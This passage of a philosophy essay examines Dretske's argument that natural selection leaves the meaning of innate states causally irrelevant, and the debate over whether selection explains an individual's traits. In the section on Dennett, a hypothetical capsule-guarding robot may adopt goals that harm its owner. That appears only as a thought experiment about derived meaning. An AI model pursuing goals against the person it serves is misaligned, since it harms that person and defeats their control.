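Learning raises a similar complication. A kitten might respond to the sound of food in several ways and keep only the response that gets her fed. This looks like selection, with the kitten's responses in place of the moths. According to *Learning and Selection* (2008), some learning processes are selection processes, though many are not. Even when learning works by selection, it selects among the responses of one animal. It can therefore explain why this kitten runs to her dish rather than staying where she is, which is a developmental explanation of the kitten.

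Learning is only one way a moth could come to have wiring A. The moth might have inherited a gene that guides a nerve fibre from the ear towards the muscles, or the fibre might have grown that way because the weather was warm while the moth was a pupa. The moth might also have learned, if moths can learn such things, from nights on which the cell fired and a bat then attacked. All three are developmental explanations of this one moth's wiring, but only the one about learning depends on the fact that the cell fires when bats are near. If warm weather connected the cell to the muscles, it would have done so even if the cell had fired at random.

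## The argument that selection history leaves meaning causally irrelevant

Moths inherit genes that guide the growth of the connection between the ear and the wings, so they do not have to learn to dive. Those genes are common because moths that had them escaped more bats. This looks like the case Dretske wanted when he set thermostats aside, since the connection exists because of what the firing indicates and not because of an engineer's beliefs.

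Dretske nevertheless denied that a moth dives because of what the firing means. He used "recruitment" for the process by which a state that already indicates F becomes a cause of M. As Ganson explains in *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, Dretske recognised two natural forms of recruitment, learning and natural selection, and in both the state gets its role because of what it indicates. But he thought only learning makes this fact relevant to what an individual animal does.

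### The steps of the argument

Dretske's argument in *Explaining Behavior* can be set out as follows:

1. C's meaning is causally relevant to what an animal does only if the fact that C indicates F helps explain why C causes M in that animal.
2. In instinctive behaviour, C causes M in a given animal because the animal inherited certain genes and grew the connection under their influence.
3. The animal would have inherited those genes and grown that connection even if C had not indicated F at any time in its life.
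4. What C indicated in earlier generations explains, through natural selection, why animals with those genes are common.
5. An explanation of why such animals are common does not explain why C causes M in this one.
6. So the fact that C indicates F does not explain why C causes M in this animal.
7. So C's meaning is causally irrelevant to the animal's instinctive behaviour, even if selection has given C a function and a meaning.

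The argument starts from Dretske's requirement on meaning, with the words "in that animal" added. Without those words, the moth would easily meet the requirement, since what the firing indicates helps explain why such firing causes dives in moths generally. Dretske added them to protect a particular kind of explanation. When we say that a man went to the kitchen because he thought there was beer in the fridge, we explain what that one man did by something about him. In a letter to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Dretske wrote that we appeal to beliefs and desires to explain patterns of behaviour that an organism acquires during its own life. Someone who thinks that instincts can also have reasons behind them will see this as an assumption rather than an argument.

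The next three steps are mostly uncontroversial. Genes never build a connection alone, but this matters only if bats also affect its growth. The Negative View, which holds that an explanation of the group does not carry over to the individual, is disputed.

Dretske was not entirely consistent about the last step. In a passage that Lockery and Stich quote, he wrote that C acquires "a genuine meaning" at the moment when the fact that it indicates F becomes relevant to explaining behaviour. If so, the moth's firing has no genuine meaning, because what it indicates never becomes relevant in this way. He also told Dennett that he did not think there could be innate concepts or beliefs. On a milder reading, selection gives the firing a meaning, but that meaning is causally irrelevant. Both readings lead to the same conclusion about the dive.

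### The moth

Dretske's example was the noctuid, a night-flying moth. In any one moth, the ear cell causes a dive because a nerve fibre grew from the ear towards the cells that control the wings while the moth was a pupa. The fibre grew there because of genes the moth inherited from its parents. No bat came near the pupa, and the fibre would have grown in the same way if the cell had been firing at random.

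The argument's appeal is easier to see if we compare this moth with a mutant from a population that has never had the connection. A chance mutation in the egg gives the mutant the same gene as the first moth, and it grows the same fibre. Both moths dive when their cells fire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, philosophers who base meaning on biological functions usually take an item's function to be what selection favoured such items for. On that view, the first moth's firing has the function of indicating bats, while the mutant's has no function yet, because none of its ancestors had the connection. But once we know which genes each moth has, we can explain how its fibre grew without mentioning the function. The function therefore seems to make no difference to why the cell causes the dive.

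A critic can object that the explanations differ when traced further back. The first moth has the gene because its parents lived long enough to pass it on, and they may have lived because they dived away from bats. The mutant has it because of an error in copying DNA. This is true, but defenders of the Negative View deny that the parents' escape explains anything about their offspring's wiring.

### The scarlet gilia

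Dretske also applied the argument to the scarlet gilia, a wildflower that changes colour at the height of summer. Butlin (2022) points out in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that some internal state of the plant must correlate with the season and cause the change. The usual explanation of the change comes from the biologists K. N. Paige and T. G. Whitham, whose research Dretske (2004) cites. Hummingbirds pollinate the red flowers early in the season. After the hummingbirds leave, the pollinators are hawkmoths, which find paler flowers more easily in the dark.

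The plant therefore meets the same conditions as the moth. Its internal state is C, the time of year is F, and the change of colour is M. C correlates with F, C causes M, and plants in which C caused M presumably left more seeds because C correlated with F. Yet few people would say that the gilia changes colour because it thinks summer is half over.

Butlin sets out Dretske's conditions for an output to count as an action:

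- Internal states of a certain kind correlate with a feature of the environment.
- The system learns to produce the output when it is in such a state.
- It learns this partly because of the correlation.

If we replaced "learns" with "evolves" in the conditions, the gilia would meet all of them, and its colour change would count as behaviour governed by thought. Dretske can therefore ask anyone who thinks selection makes meaning relevant in the moth why it does not do so in the plant.

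The example challenges his opponents but doesn't prove his point. Butlin considers the appeal to plants and thermostats a simple but unsatisfying answer to people who, like Dennett in 1991, ask why learning should be necessary. We may be reluctant to credit a plant with thoughts because it has no nervous system, or because it makes this change only once a season. Neither reason has anything to do with selection. An opponent can also deny that a state must be a thought for its meaning to matter. Ganson takes this view of flowering plants in general, which track the seasons by the length of the night, and holds that the information their internal states carry helps explain what they achieve.

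### Changing what the state indicates

If C's indicating F matters to M, removing that relation should make some difference to M. But a moth might grow up on an island without bats, where harmless crickets call at the same pitch as a hunting bat. Its ear cell fires at the crickets, so the firing no longer indicates a bat. The moth has the usual genes and wiring, so it still dives whenever the cell fires.

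Ganson illustrates Dretske's reasoning with predators of poison dart frogs. Some of these brightly coloured frogs are so poisonous that a predator would not survive to learn from its mistake. An aversion to the colours therefore has to be innate. If some of the predators become cut off from the poisonous frogs and meet only harmless species with the same colours, their visual states no longer carry information about poison but still set off the aversion. Dretske inferred that the information was irrelevant to the behaviour. He contrasted such cases with learning by reward, the only place where he found "information, and not merely the structures that carry or embody information", helping to control behaviour.

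As it stands, the test is unfair to instinct, because many trained animals would fail it too. Lockery and Stich describe a rat that gets food for pressing a lever, but only when a light is on. After training, an internal state that indicates the light causes the rat to press. If we then damaged the rat's visual system so that the same state occurred at random, the rat would press at random, at least for a while. Ganson notes that trained responses usually die out when the rewards stop, but that firm habits are a common exception.

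Dretske can hardly count this against the rat, because on his account what C indicates matters only to how the link between C and M formed. A fair test must therefore change what C indicates while the link is forming. The table compares the results for the two animals.

| Change | Moth that inherits the dive | Rat that learns to press |
|---|---|---|
| C stops indicating F once the link exists | The moth still dives | The rat still presses, at least for a while |
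| C does not indicate F while the link forms in this animal | The link forms anyway | The link does not form |
| C never indicated F in the animal's ancestors | Moths that dive would not have become common | The link forms, provided rats can still learn |

The middle row supports Dretske. If the rat's internal state had occurred at random during training, pressing after it would have brought food no more often than pressing at other times, and the rat would not have come to press in response to it. If the moth's internal state had occurred at random while the moth was growing, the moth would still have come to respond to it in the same way.

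But the result depends on whether we count the link as forming in this moth, over a few weeks, or in its ancestors, over a very long time. Over that longer period, the link did depend on what the firing indicated, and it would continue to do so on the island. Each needless dive uses time and energy, so moths that ignored the crickets would probably leave more offspring, and after enough generations few moths would dive. The rat's pressing declines in a similar way when the food stops. In this respect the rat resembles a whole population of moths, and the test cannot show whether a fact about the population's past explains what one of its members does.

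### Two routes to the conclusion

Dretske's argument combines two ideas, either of which can lead to the conclusion on its own. One is the Negative View, which holds that selection explains only which kinds of moth are common. If that is right, selection does not explain why this moth's ear cell causes it to dive, so nothing that selection depended on can explain this either.

The other idea concerns ancestors, and it would hold even if the Negative View were false. Suppose selection does explain why this moth has its wiring. The explanation would be that earlier moths' cells fired when bats were near, so diving saved those moths. What this moth's own cell indicates would still play no part, because the explanation is the same whether or not the cell indicates bats. A moth in a forest full of bats and its sibling on the island have the same ancestors, so the same selectional explanation applies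 to both, even though the cell indicates bats only in the forest.

Several philosophers have tried to block the route through the Negative View by showing that an individual's traits depend on the selection of its ancestors. Even if they succeeded, the route through ancestors would be unaffected. To block that route, a critic has to show that what ancestors' states indicated can count as what C indicates.

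The rat presses the lever this afternoon because of what its internal state indicated during training last week. The firing of its nerve cells this afternoon is a new event that did not help to form the link between that state and the lever press. Dretske must therefore count earlier states of the same animal but not those of its ancestors, and he needs a reason for this distinction.

### Whether the meaning belongs to the type

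A critic can deny that there should be any such line, because indication is a relation between types of events. A single firing either happens near a bat or does not, and only a type of firing can reliably occur when bats are near. The type includes firings of the cell in this moth, its siblings and its ancestors. If firings of this type now cause dives because the type indicated bats in the past, then what C indicates does help to explain what C causes.

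This reply also exposes a weakness in the island example. Moving the moth to the island changes what its firing indicates, but it may not change what the firing means. Dretske introduced functions so that a state could keep its meaning when its surroundings changed. If past selection fixes the function, the island moth's firing still means "bat", and each time a cricket sets it off, the moth misrepresents the cricket as a bat. The same goes for the predators that avoid harmless frogs. In both examples, then, the state keeps its meaning but is false, so neither is a case in which the behaviour continues without the meaning. People also go to the kitchen when they falsely believe that there is beer in the fridge, and nobody concludes from this that the belief's meaning is irrelevant.

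Dretske can answer that his requirement concerns indication, and that indication depends on background conditions. The firing indicated bats in the forests where the moth's ancestors lived. Saying that this type of firing indicates bats, without mentioning any conditions, leaves out part of the relation. The island moth does not live under those conditions, so he can insist that its firing does not indicate bats.

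That is correct, but it doesn't distinguish the moth from the rat. The rat's state indicated the light under the conditions of its training, and those may have ended too. Dretske also can't object that the reply appeals to types, since his own theory does too. He can still restrict the type to states of one animal, arguing that reasons must belong to the individual whose behaviour they explain. This fits how we talk about people. We would not normally say that a woman avoids snakes for a reason if the only explanation is that snakes killed some of her ancestors' neighbours. But an innate fear of snakes may still be about snakes, and someone who asks why she jumped back could reasonably want to know that.

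Dretske's better answer is to return to the Negative View. Even if what a type of firing indicated belongs to the type as a whole, it may explain only why the type is common in its present role, not why this moth has a cell in that role. The type reply is strong against the argument from ancestors, but it does not answer the argument from the Negative View.

### Selection as the source of all meaning

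Dennett objected to a more basic part of Dretske's approach, the distinction between the borrowed, or derived, meaning of a thermostat's states and the original meaning that thoughts are supposed to have. In a 1987 essay, he argued that no meaning is original in this sense. Human beings are products of natural selection, and our states get their meanings from what selection favoured them for, much as a machine's states get theirs from the purposes of its makers and users.

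Dennett began with a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. When a quarter goes in, the machine enters a certain internal state and releases a drink. Somebody then ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, size and metal as an American quarter and puts the machine into the same physical state. Dennett held that the state now means "quarter-balboa" if the new owners chose the machine because it can detect those coins. If the machine arrived by accident, the state doesn't mean "quarter-balboa" when the machine first accepts one. The inside of the machine is the same in both cases, so it can't determine which meaning the state has.

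Most philosophers would accept this about a drinks machine. To extend it to people, Dennett imagined somebody who wants to be frozen until the year 2401 and builds a robot to look after the capsule. While its owner is frozen, the robot must find energy, avoid danger, make plans and form alliances with other robots. It may even adopt goals that harm its owner. A believer in original meaning would have to say that the robot's states have only derived meaning, because the robot exists to serve somebody else's purpose. But the biologist Richard Dawkins had described animals, including us, as machines that natural selection built to preserve their genes. Dennett argued that if the robot's meanings are derived, ours are too.

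The comparison is awkward because an engineer has purposes and natural selection has none. Dennett agreed that selection involves no representation, but he thought it could still favour a design for one reason rather than another. It favoured hearts for pumping blood, for example, not for their regular sound. He also accepted that selection sometimes leaves open which of several functions a state has. In such cases, he thought, there is no further fact about what the state means, in animals or in us.

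If Dennett is right, Dretske cannot claim that the moth's firing has a lesser kind of meaning than a human belief, because both get their meaning from the same source. Dretske replied in correspondence that an artefact could acquire original meaning, but not at the moment of its creation. The robot's states would have only the functions its engineers assigned to them until it had learned from its own surroundings. Dennett did not think learning could make such a difference.

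Dretske has a more direct answer. He can grant that selection gives the firing its meaning and still ask whether the moth dives because of that meaning, since explaining how the firing came to mean "bat" does not by itself explain what its meaning does.

In Dennett's example, a newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest, which leaves it without rivals for its foster parents' food. There is plainly a good reason for this behaviour, but the chick has no idea of it. Dennett called such reasons "free-floating" and thought that a reason could belong to the animal itself to a greater or lesser degree. Dretske asked instead when a reason is the animal's own, and he thought that the reason for an innate reflex never is. Dennett's view of selection makes it harder to believe in a sharp boundary between reasons that are the animal's own and reasons that are not, but it does not show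 that the cuckoo's reason is its own.

### Explaining why behaviour succeeds

The American philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan, in *Explanation in Biopsychology*, questions whether psychology should explain why a state triggers a movement. She regards beliefs, desires and other mental states as biological categories, like limbs and hormones. Giving the function of such an item means describing how earlier items of the same kind helped their owners survive and reproduce. The main task of biopsychology, her name for one part of psychology, is to explain how behaviour performs its functions when it does so.

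This differs from a search for laws about what animals usually do, because many functions fail more often than they succeed. A predator may miss its prey many times for every catch, and a mating display may fail repeatedly before it attracts a mate. Whether behaviour succeeds also depends on conditions outside the body. Millikan compares studying behaviour without its environment to studying digestion without food. In her view, an account of the moth's dive therefore can't stop at the wings. It must also explain how the dive gets the moth away from a bat, which requires mentioning that the cell fires when a bat is near.

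Ganson develops a similar reply into a test, in which we change the information that a state carries but not its causal role. In an invented example, predators turn away from 100 brightly coloured frogs, of which 90 are poisonous, so the response is right 90% of the time. If harmless mimics then spread until only 10 of the 100 frogs are poisonous, the response is right 10% of the time. The predators see the same colours and make the same movements throughout. Since only the information has changed, Ganson concludes that it helps explain the success of the behaviour.

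The philosopher William Ramsey had argued that states of this kind are no more representations than the firing pin of a gun. The pin's movement correlates with the pulling of the trigger, but we can explain how the gun fires without mentioning that the pin carries information. Ganson answers with molluscs that close their shells when a shadow falls on them. A shadow matters to a mollusc only because it often indicates that a predator is near. In waters without such predators, the same reflex would produce almost nothing but false alarms. The firing pin, by contrast, only has to transmit the pull of the trigger, so its success does not depend on what else its movement correlates with.

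Ganson's test works less neatly for some reflexes. The pupil narrows in bright light because the eye has to deal with the brightness itself. There is no further condition, like a predator behind a shadow, whose connection with the light we could break. Ganson still thinks the state carries information, but he has to support this by pointing out that the reflex has the same structure of signal and response as the others.

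Dretske can accept all these results and say that they concern a different question. Ganson openly changes what the information is supposed to explain, from the production of behaviour to its success. Dretske began with a man who walked to the kitchen. The beer in the fridge would help explain why the trip succeeded, but the man's belief was meant to explain why he went, and it would have to do that even if the fridge were empty. Likewise, the absence of bats explains why the island moth's dive is useless but not why the moth dives.

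Buller, in *Individualism and Evolutionary Psychology*, rejects another of Millikan's conclusions, that evolutionary explanations rule out individualism because they have to refer to the organism's surroundings. Individualism is, roughly, the view that psychology should classify mental states by what is inside the organism. Buller argues that Millikan misunderstands the role of references to the surroundings, and that evolutionary psychology is fully consistent with individualism. If he is right, the importance of bats in the moth's evolution does not show that a description of the state that makes it dive has to mention them.

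Millikan gives another example that is harder to fit into Dretske's argument. Ducklings inherit a mechanism that makes them remember what their mother looks like. Its general function is the same in every duckling, but each memory it produces has its own particular function. If a duckling's mother is called Sabatha, its memory is for recognising Sabatha, and perhaps no state in any earlier animal had that function. So a state can get its function from selection even though the states of the duckling's ancestors indicated something else, and an explanation based on ancestors' states does not cover everything that selection makes possible. Dretske could reply that the duckling forms the memory during its own life by seeing its mother, so the case belongs with learning, although no reward need be involved.

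The moth case needs no such reply, because the moth's cell has the same function in every generation. Millikan can explain why the island moth dives at all by saying that dives like this one saved its ancestors from bats. Whether that helps explain why this particular moth dives depends on whether the Negative View is true.

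## Whether selection can explain one individual's traits

Defenders of the Negative View deny only that selection can explain why this moth has wiring A, as opposed to this very same moth lacking it. Much of the dispute depends on the words "this very same moth".

The view that selection cannot explain an individual's traits has the odd consequence that it cannot explain why an individual is so well adapted. Birch describes a chameleon that crawls out of its egg, climbs a tree and catches an insect with its tongue. A biologist who knew exactly how its tongue and claws had grown might still wonder why they suit a chameleon's life so well. We would normally answer by appealing to selection, but this view rules out that answer for any one chameleon.

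A short argument seems to avoid this consequence:

1. Selection for wiring A helps explain why this moth's ancestors reproduced.
2. Anything that helps explain why they reproduced helps explain why this moth exists.
3. Anything that helps explain why this moth exists helps explain why it has wiring A.
4. So selection for wiring A helps explain why this moth has wiring A.

Birch shows that the argument would also justify false explanations. Suppose the moth's ancestors also escaped birds because they had mottled wings, which this moth lacks. By the same steps, selection for mottled wings would explain why the moth's ear is connected to its muscles. In Birch's own example, a man explains his opposable thumb by saying that his ancestors benefited from having an appendix. The third step must be false, because something can explain why an animal exists without explaining every trait it has. Critics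 of the Negative View therefore need a closer link between selection and the trait.

### Cumulative selection

Karen Neander proposed such a link in 1988 and developed it in 1995. She accused Sober of treating selection as a sieve that only removes things and of considering only one round of sieving. Complex traits arise over many rounds, and what selection has already made common affects what can arise next.

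Suppose that, in an invented population of 1,000 moths, each moth with wiring A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hatching with a new mutation that makes its dive faster. If *n* moths have wiring A, the chance that at least one has the mutation is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. With 100 carriers of wiring A, this is about 10% in each generation. With 900 carriers, it is about 59%, and the average wait for the first fast diver falls from more than ten generations to fewer than two. At the survival rates used earlier, predation by bats would raise the number of carriers from 100 to 900 in about eleven generations.

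The effect is much greater when a trait needs several mutations. A moth would have a one in a billion chance of acquiring three such mutations at once. But if each mutation is useful by itself, selection can spread the first through the population before the second occurs, and the second before the third. Each new mutation then only has to occur in one of about 1,000 moths that already have the earlier ones.

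Buller explains Neander's argument with a simple organism that has one parent and one copy of each gene. Three of its genes mutated one after another, and selection spread each new version to every member of the species before the next mutation. Together, the three new genes produce a trait. To explain why one organism has the trait, we could describe how the genes produced it during development. Neander argues that the explanation becomes more complete if we add that the organism inherited the genes from its parent. If we keep tracing the genes back through its ancestors, we reach the selection without which the three genes would probably never have come together.

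*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026), which favours Neander's side, notes that Sober agreed with her that cumulative selection is the basic mechanism by which adaptations arise from random variation. The paper leaves the rest of their debate aside. Sober replied to Neander that cumulative selection explains why fast-diving moths come to exist, but not why any one of them is fast rather than slow.

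The numbers support him on this point. Selection raised the chance that some moth would be a fast diver from 10% to 59%, but each carrier's chance stayed at 1 in 1,000. Likewise, selling more lottery tickets makes it more likely that somebody will win but doesn't improve any particular ticket's chance. So the number of other carriers seems irrelevant to why the first fast diver hatched with the mutation rather than without it.

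According to Cheng (2025), in *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection*, the two philosophers made little progress with each other. Sober could not see how cumulative selection refuted his view, and Neander thought he had missed her point. Cheng credits Denis Walsh with clearing up the confusion in 1998, by separating two claims that sound alike:

- Selection explains why there is a moth in the population with wiring A.
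- There is a moth in the population of which selection explains why it has wiring A.

The first can be true when the second is false, just as the rules of a lottery can explain why somebody won without explaining why Ann did. Sober denied only the second. Walsh also pointed out that Neander's question about whether selection is creative is about types of trait, whereas Sober's is about why one animal has a trait.

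### Whether the same moth could have had other parents

The lottery comparison works for the first fast-diving moth, but later ones inherited the mutation. Perhaps one of them would have inherited something else if selection had gone differently. Sober considered this possibility in his 1995 reply to Neander, using a small family tree. One organism has trait G and leaves two offspring, which also have G. Another has trait B and leaves none. Selection for G explains why the first organism has offspring and the second doesn't. But Sober argued that the two offspring would have had G even if the second organism had also reproduced.

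Walsh turned this into a general test of whether selection explains an individual's traits. The test is whether changing only the selection pressures would have changed that individual's genes. He argued that it would not, even for traits that depend on many genes, which Neander had thought were an exception.

Joel Pust noticed a gap in Sober's argument. If selection had favoured B, the same two offspring might have been born to the other parent and inherited B from it. To rule this out, Sober needs origin essentialism, the doctrine that an organism could not have come from parents other than its actual ones. Pust took the idea from the philosopher Saul Kripke. With this premise added, the argument that Birch reconstructs from Sober, Walsh and Pust runs as follows for a moth with one parent:

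1. Selection for wiring A rather than wiring B helps explain why this moth has A rather than B only if the moth would have had B had selection favoured B.
2. This moth could not have had a different parent.
3. If selection had favoured B, the moth's parent would either have left no offspring or have left offspring with the same wiring as its actual ones.
4. So if selection had favoured B, this moth would either not have existed or still have had A.
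5. So selection does not help explain why this moth has A rather than B.

Mohan Matthen disputed the second premise in 1999. He considered animals that reproduce sexually, where a change in selection might replace only one parent. Suppose a male moth mates with a female that has the same wiring as he does, because bats have eaten most of the moths with the other wiring. If selection had favoured the other wiring, he might have mated with a different female and had an offspring with different genes. Matthen asked what justified Sober's assumption that this offspring would have been a different individual. He suggested thinking of an organism as a container that might have held different genes. In his view, population genetics does not need origin essentialism, and Sober's reliance on it was gratuitous.

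Lewens replied that the idea of a container is unclear. He argued that once we make it precise, either it conflicts with Matthen's own position or it becomes arbitrary which possible organism counts as this one. Cheng adds that the models of population genetics describe idealised populations of genes and traits, not individual organisms. If so, population genetics supports neither origin essentialism nor Matthen's alternative.

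Helgeson argues that both sides need a theory of identity. Defenders of the Negative View have to explain why the other female's offspring would be a different moth, and their critics why it would be the same one. The critics' task is harder in one way, because Sober needs only a necessary condition for being the same organism, which is all that origin essentialism provides. Critics need a sufficient condition to show that the same moth would have had other wiring, and Helgeson finds none in the literature beyond Matthen's brief suggestion.

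Helgeson shows that we apply this standard even to everyday claims about what would have happened to the same person, although it may seem too demanding. If he says that he arrived at work at 9:00 because he took the subway, and would have arrived at 9:30 had he walked, nobody asks him to prove that the man who walked would have been him. But suppose he says that he arrived at 9:00 rather than 9:30 because he did not die in his sleep. Asked how he could have died and still arrived at 9:30, he points to security footage of his colleague Charlotte walking in at that time. We would reject this because the footage shows Charlotte, not him.

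Helgeson suggests that we usually rely on continuity over time to judge whether individuals in two possible histories are the same. The man who walks to work is the same person as the man who takes the subway because both are continuous with the man who woke up that morning. We can't apply this standard to the moth, because if selection had differed among its ancestors, the two histories would have separated before the moth existed, so they share no earlier stage of the moth.

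Witteveen thinks that even if the critics had a plausible theory on which an organism could have had other parents, they would still have to show that a change in selection would have caused this organism to be born to those other parents. Suppose bats had eaten our moth's parent, and a neighbour with wiring B had left one more offspring as a result. Even if that offspring could have been our moth, the bats' eating the parent would not make it our moth rather than a new one.

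This doesn't prove origin essentialism, and a critic can fairly say that biology should not depend on it. But dropping the doctrine doesn't by itself show that selection made any difference to this moth's wiring.

### Birch's attack on the counterfactual test

Birch accepts origin essentialism for the sake of argument and attacks the first premise. That premise is a case of a more general test: the fact that A happened rather than B explains why C happened rather than D only if D would have happened had B happened.

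Birch imagines trying to travel from London to Paris when there are leaves on the line in London and the train drivers in Paris are on strike. Removing either obstacle alone would not have got him to Paris, because the other would still have stopped him. Neither obstacle passes the test, yet both help explain why he is stuck in London.

He then describes a dark moth that inherited its colour from dark parents. Selection against pale moths was so strong that pale parents would have died before breeding. If its parents had been pale, the moth would never have been born, so it would not have been pale. According to the test, the parents' genes therefore do not help explain the moth's colour. Birch thinks it is more reasonable to give up the test than to accept this.

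He replaces it with a procedure from the philosopher Michael Strevens. To explain why one thing happened rather than another, we first give a true account of what happened. We then construct the most plausible account of how the other thing might have happened. The events we had to change, which Strevens calls switching events, explain the difference. For example, Rasputin's killers drowned him rather than throwing him into a volcano. In the most plausible story with a volcano, there is a crater nearby and no river, so the presence of a river and the absence of a crater explain why they drowned him.

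Birch applies this to an organism that has two favourable genes and asks why it does not have less fit versions of both. For it to have had those versions, mutations would have had to occur in its ancestors. But under the actual selection pressures, such mutants would have died out before this organism was born. The most plausible scenario in which it has the less fit versions therefore involves both different mutations and different selection, so selection is one of the switching events. Birch expects the same result whenever the alternative trait could only have arisen through a series of unfit intermediate forms. His examples are why a fish has gills rather than lungs and why a bat has fur rather than feathers.

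### Witteveen's defence

Witteveen answers that anyone who asks a contrastive question takes certain things for granted. Someone who asks why Thom has blue eyes rather than brown assumes that Thom exists. The full question is "Given that Thom exists, why are his eyes blue rather than brown?", so anyone who begins an answer with "If Thom had not existed" has misunderstood it.

Witteveen first uses this point against Bence Nanay, who had argued that selection matters because food and other resources are limited. In Nanay's example, an organism inherits a trait from its mother, who survived to breed only because the organism's uncle, who lacked the trait, had died. Nanay concluded that whether the organism has this trait rather than another depends on whether its mother had the trait and survived. But if its mother had died young, the organism would not have existed at all, so her survival does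 not explain why it has this trait rather than another. Helgeson (2013), in *What selection can and cannot explain*, likewise concluded that Nanay had not addressed Sober's position.

Birch's dark moth example raises a similar problem because Birch considers only what would have happened if the moth's parents had been pale and had died. Witteveen argues that to ask why the moth is dark rather than pale, we have to consider a situation in which it exists and is pale. In that situation its parents' pale genes make it pale, so the original test gives the right result about the parents' genes. Witteveen also rejects the comparison with Birch's London example, in which the leaves and the strike both guarantee that Birch stays in London. He denies that selection and the parents' genes both guarantee the moth's colour, since selection can affect whether the moth exists, but only the genes affect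 its colour.

The table gives the possible combinations, assuming no new mutations and selection strong enough to stop parents of the disfavoured colour from breeding.

| Parents | Selection against pale | No selection on colour | Selection against dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | Dark moth | Dark moth | No moth |
| Pale | No moth | Pale moth | Pale moth |

The actual moth is in the top left corner. If we change only its parents' colour, there is no moth, which led Birch to reject the test. In the middle column, where there is no selection on colour, changing the parents' colour changes the moth's colour. Changing the selection pressures doesn't turn a dark moth pale or a pale moth dark in either row. Selection and the parents' colour can both seem to explain the moth's colour because we have to change them together to get from the actual moth to a pale one.

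Witteveen makes the same reply to Birch's use of Strevens. A different selective regime is part of the account of the organism with two other genes, but only because the organism would not otherwise exist. The regime is therefore a condition for asking why the organism has its traits, and is not a switching event that explains them. A critic might want one explanation that covers both the organism's existence and its traits. Witteveen replies that this would either combine answers to two separate questions, which the Negative View allows, or confusedly try to explain the organism's existence while taking it for granted.

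The table seems to me a good reason to side with Witteveen about colour, though it leaves a choice about which question to ask.

 

### Two questions and three counterexamples

Cheng thinks much of the disagreement comes from people asking different questions. If we ask why this moth both exists and has wiring A, selection helps explain it, because the moth might not have existed without selection. If we take the moth's existence for granted and ask why it has A rather than B, defenders of the Negative View say selection does not help. Cheng considers both questions legitimate.

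Helgeson had already suggested that some critics care only about the question without a contrast. He noted that Neander and Nanay often play down the words after "rather than" or leave them out. On this reading, these critics don't contradict Sober.

Cheng nevertheless argues that the Negative View is false as a universal claim, even about the contrastive question. He gives three kinds of counterexample:

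- **Symbiosis.** An animal picks up microbes during its life. The microbes come in two competing types, which give their host different traits, and selection has made one type dominant. If selection had favoured the other type, the same animal would have picked up those microbes and had the other trait.
- **Gene transfer.** A bacterium receives a gene directly from a bacterium of another species. If selection had removed the gene from the donor's species, the same recipient would have lacked it.
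- **Selection among genes.** A male mouse has a gene on his X chromosome that stops sperm without the gene from maturing. He therefore fathers only daughters, and selection in favour of the gene helps explain why.

In the first two cases, the individual exists whichever way selection goes, so the argument doesn't need a theory about who its parents might have been. The symbiosis case resembles Lewens's example of a trait that depends on an animal's neighbours, and Witteveen could again call the explanation developmental. Some defenders have instead limited the Negative View to genes, but the bacterium is a counterexample to that version too.

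Brian McLoone, who defended such a version in 2013, replied that a bacterium without the gene would not be the same bacterium, and that such transfers are exceptions. Cheng finds neither reply convincing, because one small addition to a bacterium's genes does not change which bacterium it is, and such transfers are common among microbes. A better reply uses Witteveen's definition, which covers only individuals born in the population where the selection occurred, because the recipient belongs to another species. But this reply would fail if the bacterium had received the gene from another bacterium in its own population.

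The mouse example poses less of a problem. The sorting is among his own sperm, so it can affect a trait of the mouse just as sorting a kitten's responses can affect what the kitten does. The example does not show that selection among mice explains any one mouse's traits.

The Negative View therefore needs some exceptions, but Cheng accepts that it holds in many cases. His examples don't affect the argument about the moth, because the moth got its wiring genes from its parents in the ordinary way. *Natural Selection's Explanatory Scope* (McLoone 2022) still listed whether selection explains individual traits among the open disputes about selection.

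### Consequences for the argument about meaning

If the Negative View is true of the moth, Dretske's first argument for his conclusion succeeds, because what the firing indicated in earlier generations explains why moths with this wiring are common, but not why the firing causes this particular moth to dive.

Dretske's question about structuring causes seems to be contrastive. We ask why a thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine, taking the thermostat for granted. A critic might drop the contrast and reply that selection still explains the whole fact that there is a moth here whose firing makes it dive. But this makes relevance too easy to achieve, because selection for mottled wings or good digestion also helps explain why this moth exists, and so helps explain the whole fact. If the firing's meaning mattered to the dive only as the ancestors' digestion did, few people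 would say that the moth dives because of what the firing means.

The contrastive question also suits Dretske's comparison with learning. A rat exists before its training begins, so the continuity that Helgeson describes is enough to make the untrained and trained rat the same animal. We can therefore say that this rat would not have learned to press the lever if its training had been different, without assuming origin essentialism.

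Birch's criterion would help the critic less than it appears to, even if Witteveen's objection to it failed. If this moth lacked the connection, the most plausible reason may be that a new mutation in the egg stopped the nerve fibre from growing. That would require no change in selection, since bats could remove the moth only after it had hatched. Selection would be a switching event only for a more distant contrast, such as a moth with an elaborate defence that its ancestors could have evolved only by passing through unfit forms. Whether selection explains the dive would then depend on what we compare the dive with.

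If a critic refuted the Negative View for the moth, perhaps by defending a theory on which the same moth could have had other parents, Dretske would lose the first route but not the second. The selectional explanation would still not depend on what this moth's own firing indicates.

The critic would therefore still have to show that what the ancestors' firings indicated makes the meaning of this moth's firing relevant. The critic could do so by replying that indication belongs to a type of state, which includes the ancestors' firings. That reply failed earlier only because it did not refute the Negative View, so a critic who could refute that view and defend the reply would have answered both routes.

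## How learning is said to make meaning relevant

Dretske thought that meaning comes to matter through learning. An animal that learns acquires a new connection while it is already dealing with the world, so what its internal states indicated during that time can help explain why the connection formed. A moth, by contrast, has its wiring before it ever meets a bat, so nothing its ear cell indicates during its life can explain that wiring.

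### A bird that learns to peck

Butlin explains recruitment with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The process has four steps:

1. The bird's visual system already enters a certain state, C, when a red pellet is in view. C indicates red pellets but does not yet make the bird peck.
2. As the bird explores, it pecks at various things. When it pecks while in state C, it gets a tasty pellet.
3. These rewards strengthen the connection between C and pecking.
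4. Eventually C causes the bird to peck. On Dretske's account, C now has the function of indicating red pellets, and when C occurs the bird "believes" that there is one in front of it.

C causes pecking in this bird because pecking while in state C brought food, and it brought food because C occurred only when a red pellet was there. The fact that C indicated red pellets is therefore part of the explanation of why C causes pecking in this individual bird. Nobody had to know what C indicated, so unlike a thermostat's meaning, C's meaning does not come from a designer.

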